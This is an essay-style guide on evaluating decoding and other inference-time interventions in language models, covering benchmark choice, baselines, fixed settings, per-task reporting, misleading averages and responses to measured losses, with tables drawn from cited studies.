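HELM, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), has broader metrics. It measures bias and toxicity as well as accuracy, covers MMLU-Pro, GPQA, IFEval and WildBench, and lets users inspect individual responses (Stanford CRFM, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*). *HELM Arabic* (2025) extends it to Arabic. However, according to HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have maintained the software as time allows since June 1, 2026, with no new features or leaderboard results, and some tests may break as outside services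 change. HELM still works for existing tests, but relying on it for a new long-term project is risky.

LiveBench replaces its questions over time so that models are less likely to have seen them in training. LiveBench's 2024 description lists 18 tasks in six categories: maths, reasoning, coding, language, data analysis and instruction following. Every question has an objective answer that can be scored without a judge model. This makes scoring easier but rules out most open-ended writing. LiveBench also has no category for factual recall. Each release has a fixed set of tasks, according to Epoch AI's *LiveBench*, so the baseline and the modified model should answer the same release. Inspect Evals' *LiveBench* lets users select a release by date.

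### Choosing the baselines

A study's baselines should include greedy decoding and the model developer's recommended settings. Greedy decoding is a familiar reference point, while the recommended settings are closer to what users get. A method that beats only the weaker of the two may just be correcting a poor default, as AutoDeco mostly did for one model on IFEval.

In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) show how much the baseline can matter. They measured how much a step-by-step prompt improved accuracy over a direct answer, which they obtained in two ways. For the "requested" baseline, they asked the model for its final answer without any working. For the "forced" baseline, they wrote the opening of the answer for the model and stopped it after at most 16 more tokens.

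Many models reasoned in writing even when told not to. Across 29 open-weight models, 43% of the GSM8K answers given under this instruction ran past 16 tokens, and most of these contained a reasoning step. The baseline therefore already included some of the benefit of written reasoning that the study was trying to measure.

| Benchmark | Qwen4-Max gain, requested baseline | Qwen4-Max gain, forced baseline | Pairs of open-weight models that changed order |
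|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.4 | 6.1 | 20% |
| MATH500 | 2.7 | 16.0 | 21% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 8.0 | 16.2 | 18% |

Qwen4-Max is a commercial model and was run with its reasoning mode off. The last column gives the share of pairs in which changing the baseline reversed which model gained more from the step-by-step prompt. Changing the prompt's wording and layout reversed only 4% to 8% of pairs.

The choice of baseline can also determine whether a result is a gain or a loss. Showing the open-weight models five questions with their answers lowered average GSM8K accuracy by 5.67 points under the requested baseline but raised it by 2.87 points under the forced one. The examples nearly stopped the models from writing long answers, so they removed reasoning that had raised accuracy in the requested baseline and was already absent from the forced one.

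These experiments changed the prompt, so they don't isolate the effect of decoding. But when Ariel and colleagues switched a built-in reasoning mode on and off in eight models, changing the baseline still reversed the order of 11 of the 28 model pairs on GSM8K.

Ariel and colleagues conclude that neither baseline suits every purpose and that a team should choose the one that matches how it will run its models. They simulated a team that could use step-by-step prompts for only a third of its models. If the team would ask for direct answers in normal use but chose the models by their gains over forced answers, it gave up another 13 points per chosen model on MATH500. They also recommend reporting how often models gave long responses when asked for direct answers, which can be measured without an answer key.

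An intervention that uses much more computing needs a third baseline, a simple method that uses the same amount. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) compared three methods: majority voting over 20 answers, a debate among six copies of a model (18 queries), and Reflexion, in which a model repeatedly criticises and retries its own answer (up to 19 queries). Voting did best on every dataset but one, where it did about as well as the others. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) found the same for Reflexion and a similar method on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

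Power sampling generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary decoding on MATH500, so a fair equal-compute baseline would be a vote among nine ordinary answers. Contrastive decoding hardly needs this baseline, because O'Brien and Lewis estimate that it added only 3.25% to the computation. The equal-compute baseline helps an operator decide whether the method is worth the extra computation, but the side effect is still the change from the unmodified model.

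### One setting for every task

The researcher should choose the intervention strength on practice questions from the target task, then keep it fixed for every task in the suite. *DyCon* does something similar, fitting its difficulty estimator to 600 maths problems and using the same estimator on every benchmark, including TriviaQA.

Results that use a different intervention setting for each task belong in a separate table, and their baseline should get the same amount of tuning. The best of 50 settings will usually beat a single default, partly by luck.

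Min-p sampling removes tokens whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's. Its defenders had reported better results than with other samplers. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025) compared samplers on GSM8K, giving each the same number of settings to try. As that number varied from 1 to 100, min-p had no consistent advantage.

### What to report for each task

*CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (2026) comes close to a complete report for one task. Its method monitors a small compressed model as it reasons and regenerates parts of the answer when the monitor detects a problem. These are the results on Omni-MATH, a set of hard maths problems:

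| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Sample | 500 problems, three runs each |
| Baseline score | 16.67% (250 of 1,500) |
| Modified score | 16.60% (249 of 1,500) |
| Change | −0.07 points |
| 95% interval | −0.33 to +0.20 points |
| Wrong to right, right to wrong | 2, 3 |
| Tokens generated per answer | 6,883 before, 7,028 after |
| Answers in which the method intervened | 4.6% |

The last row helps explain the tiny change. The method intervened in 22.6% of answers on MATH500 but rarely did here, so this result is weak evidence about tasks where the monitor triggers more often.

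With a different scoring program, both versions scored about 36%, more than twice their original scores, but the change was still −0.07 points. The scorer's large effect on absolute scores is another reason to rerun the baseline instead of copying its score from an earlier paper.

The table should also give the share of answers the scorer couldn't parse. In the chain-of-thought study, one large Qwen model left out the required box around the answer in 81% of its direct GSM8K replies. A strict scorer would have marked all of these wrong.

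Measuring output length and readability can also rule out explanations for a gain. When O'Brien and Lewis sampled GSM8K solutions, contrastive decoding raised accuracy from 44.6% to 51.1%. The share of readable answers barely changed, from 95.2% to 95.6%, and the average length rose only from 215 to 217 characters, so better formatting and longer answers can't account for most of the improvement.

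### Points and percentages

A change in points can look small when the baseline is low. In Karan and Du's results, low-temperature sampling lowered Qwen2.5-7B's AlpacaEval score by 1.76 points and raised its MATH500 score by 13.0 points, and each change was about a quarter of the baseline score.

Percentages exaggerate changes from very low baselines, though. A rise from 1% to 2% is a 100% improvement, even if it means only one more correct answer per hundred questions. *1GC-7RC* (2026), a benchmark for AI research agents, averages percentage changes across seven tasks because their metrics have different units. Its formula gives an average gain of 17% across the four low-temperature results for Qwen2.5-7B, with over half of the total gain coming from HumanEval.

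Near the top of the scale, the change in errors can be more informative than the change in score. *DUMB* (2023), a Dutch benchmark, measures the share of the baseline's errors that a model removes, so a rise from 80% to 85% is a 25% reduction. *skLEP* (2025) uses the same measure for Slovak because a single point means more on an easy task than on a hard one. For someone who has to correct every error by hand, a drop from 95% to 94% means 20% more errors to correct, while a drop from 75% to 74% means only 4% more.

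A "5% drop" from a baseline score of 60% could mean a fall to 55% or to 57%, depending on whether the 5% is in percentage points or relative to the baseline. The simplest solution is to report the change in points next to the baseline score, so that readers can calculate the relative change.

Scores on multiple-choice tests also need to be compared with chance. AQuA has five options, so guessing would score about 20%. Contrastive decoding lowered LLaMA 7B's AQuA score from 21.0% to 19.0%, but both scores are close to chance, so the drop isn't evidence of lost ability. The test also can't show that an intervention is safe when the model has no measurable skill to lose.

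If the baseline answered every question correctly in its only run, any change in the score must be a loss, so ordinary randomness will look like harm. A second baseline run would show whether answers also change without the intervention.

### What an average can hide

O'Brien and Lewis also tested contrastive decoding on eight multiple-choice tasks, using it to rank the options rather than to generate text. The last three rows show averages of these results.

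| Task | Baseline | β = 0.5 | Change | β = 1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 79.1 | 79.0 | −0.1 | 76.9 | −2.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 56.1 | 59.5 | +3.4 | 59.7 | +3.6 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 84.2 | 84.3 | +0.1 | 84.1 | −0.1 |
| HellaSwag (commonsense) | 84.2 | 87.4 | +3.2 | 88.0 | +3.8 |
| PIQA (physical commonsense) | 82.6 | 83.1 | +0.5 | 82.9 | +0.3 |
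| SIQA (social situations) | 52.3 | 53.3 | +1.0 | 53.3 | +1.0 |
| WinoGrande (ambiguous pronouns) | 77.3 | 77.8 | +0.5 | 76.5 | −0.8 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 63.5 | 63.4 | −0.1 | 63.2 | −0.3 |
| Average printed in the paper | 72.4 | 74.9 | +2.5 | 74.5 | +2.1 |
| Average of all eight | 72.4 | 73.5 | +1.1 | 73.1 | +0.7 |
| Average without MMLU | 73.7 | 74.9 | +1.2 | 74.5 | +0.8 |

The printed baseline average matches the scores for all eight tasks, but the other two averages match only if MMLU is left out, which raises them because MMLU has one of the lowest scores. When every average uses the same tasks, the gain at β = 0.5 is 1.1 or 1.2 points, less than half the apparent 2.5. This looks like a simple slip, and it appears in the latest version of the paper, which O'Brien and Lewis posted on September 29, 2023. Readers could find it only because the paper also gives every task's score.

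Even a correct average can hide losses on individual tasks. At β = 1, the average rose by 0.7 points, but four of the eight scores fell. ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag gained 7.4 points between them, while the other six tasks lost a total of 2.1. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) points out that the easiest way to raise an average is to concentrate on the tasks with the most room for improvement. Raising the average of eight tasks by one point takes a total gain of eight points, which could all come from one task.

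The choice of tasks also determines how much each domain counts in the average. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) warns that a domain gets extra influence when several tasks are built from the same data. ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge come from one collection of science questions, so that collection counts for a quarter of the average here. The median change, only +0.1 points at β = 1, is less sensitive to large gains than the average is, but it would also hide the ARC-Easy loss. Averaging each method's rank across tasks ignores the size of the changes.

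### A sample table

This table uses results from Wang, Deng and colleagues for low-temperature decoding on a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Each score is the average of three runs.

| Test | Questions | Standard decoding | Low temperature | Change | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 500 | 70.5 | 75.2 | +4.7 | 1.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 40.4 | 38.2 | −2.2 | 1.1 |
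| HumanEval | 164 | 77.0 | 75.0 | −2.0 | 1.5 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 60 | 39.4 | 33.9 | −5.6 | 1.8 |

The standard errors reflect only the published variation between runs. An interval for AIME that also accounted for its having only 60 problems would be considerably wider. The table would also need flips, output lengths and the share of unreadable answers, which might show whether low temperature made the model repeat itself on AIME. On the paper's other two models, the MATH500 score changed by −1.9 and +0.2 points and the GPQA score rose slightly on both, so the table shows the effect of low temperature on one model, not its effect in general.

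An operator eventually has to choose one setting and may want to combine the changes into a single number, but the choice of weights can reverse the decision. The equal-weight average of the four changes is −1.3 points. If 90% of an operator's requests resembled MATH500 and 10% resembled GPQA, the weighted average would be +4.0 points. A weighted average is most useful when the weights come from real traffic and an error does about the same harm on every task. If a wrong answer about medicine does more harm than a wrong answer in a maths exercise, the weights should reflect that harm as well as traffic.

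The worst task, here AIME, needs its own line because gains on other tasks don't help users who make that kind of request. Its score change can also be misleading, since the lowest of many noisy results is usually negative. With ten unaffected tasks and a standard error of one point each, the worst would show an average loss of about 1.5 points. The largest-drop test accounts for this.

The full table of changes is the best default, since a summary omits the per-task results that readers would need to calculate a different one. If researchers also want an overall score, they should state its weights before running the tests and report the task with the largest loss next to it.

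### Responding to a measured loss

A loss smaller than the margin the operator set in advance may not need a response. If a loss comes from unreadable or unfinished answers, changing the parser or the token limit may fix it without changing the intervention.

The simplest way to reduce losses outside the targeted task is to lower the intervention's strength. On the eight multiple-choice tasks, reducing β from 1 to 0.5 cut the ARC-Easy loss from 2.2 points to 0.1 and slightly raised the overall average. On other tasks, a weaker setting will probably lose some of the target gain, so the operator needs to compare scores at several strengths and then test the chosen one on new questions.

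Routing applies an intervention only to the requests it is likely to help. Suppose the intervention raises maths scores by 4 points and lowers trivia scores by 2.5, and a classifier identifies the question type correctly 95% of the time. If the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to the intervention's effects, the maths gain is 3.8 points and the trivia loss is about 0.1. But real requests can combine tasks, such as a maths explanation in exactly 100 words, and the classifier may do worse on these than on benchmark questions. The operator should therefore rerun the whole suite with routing.
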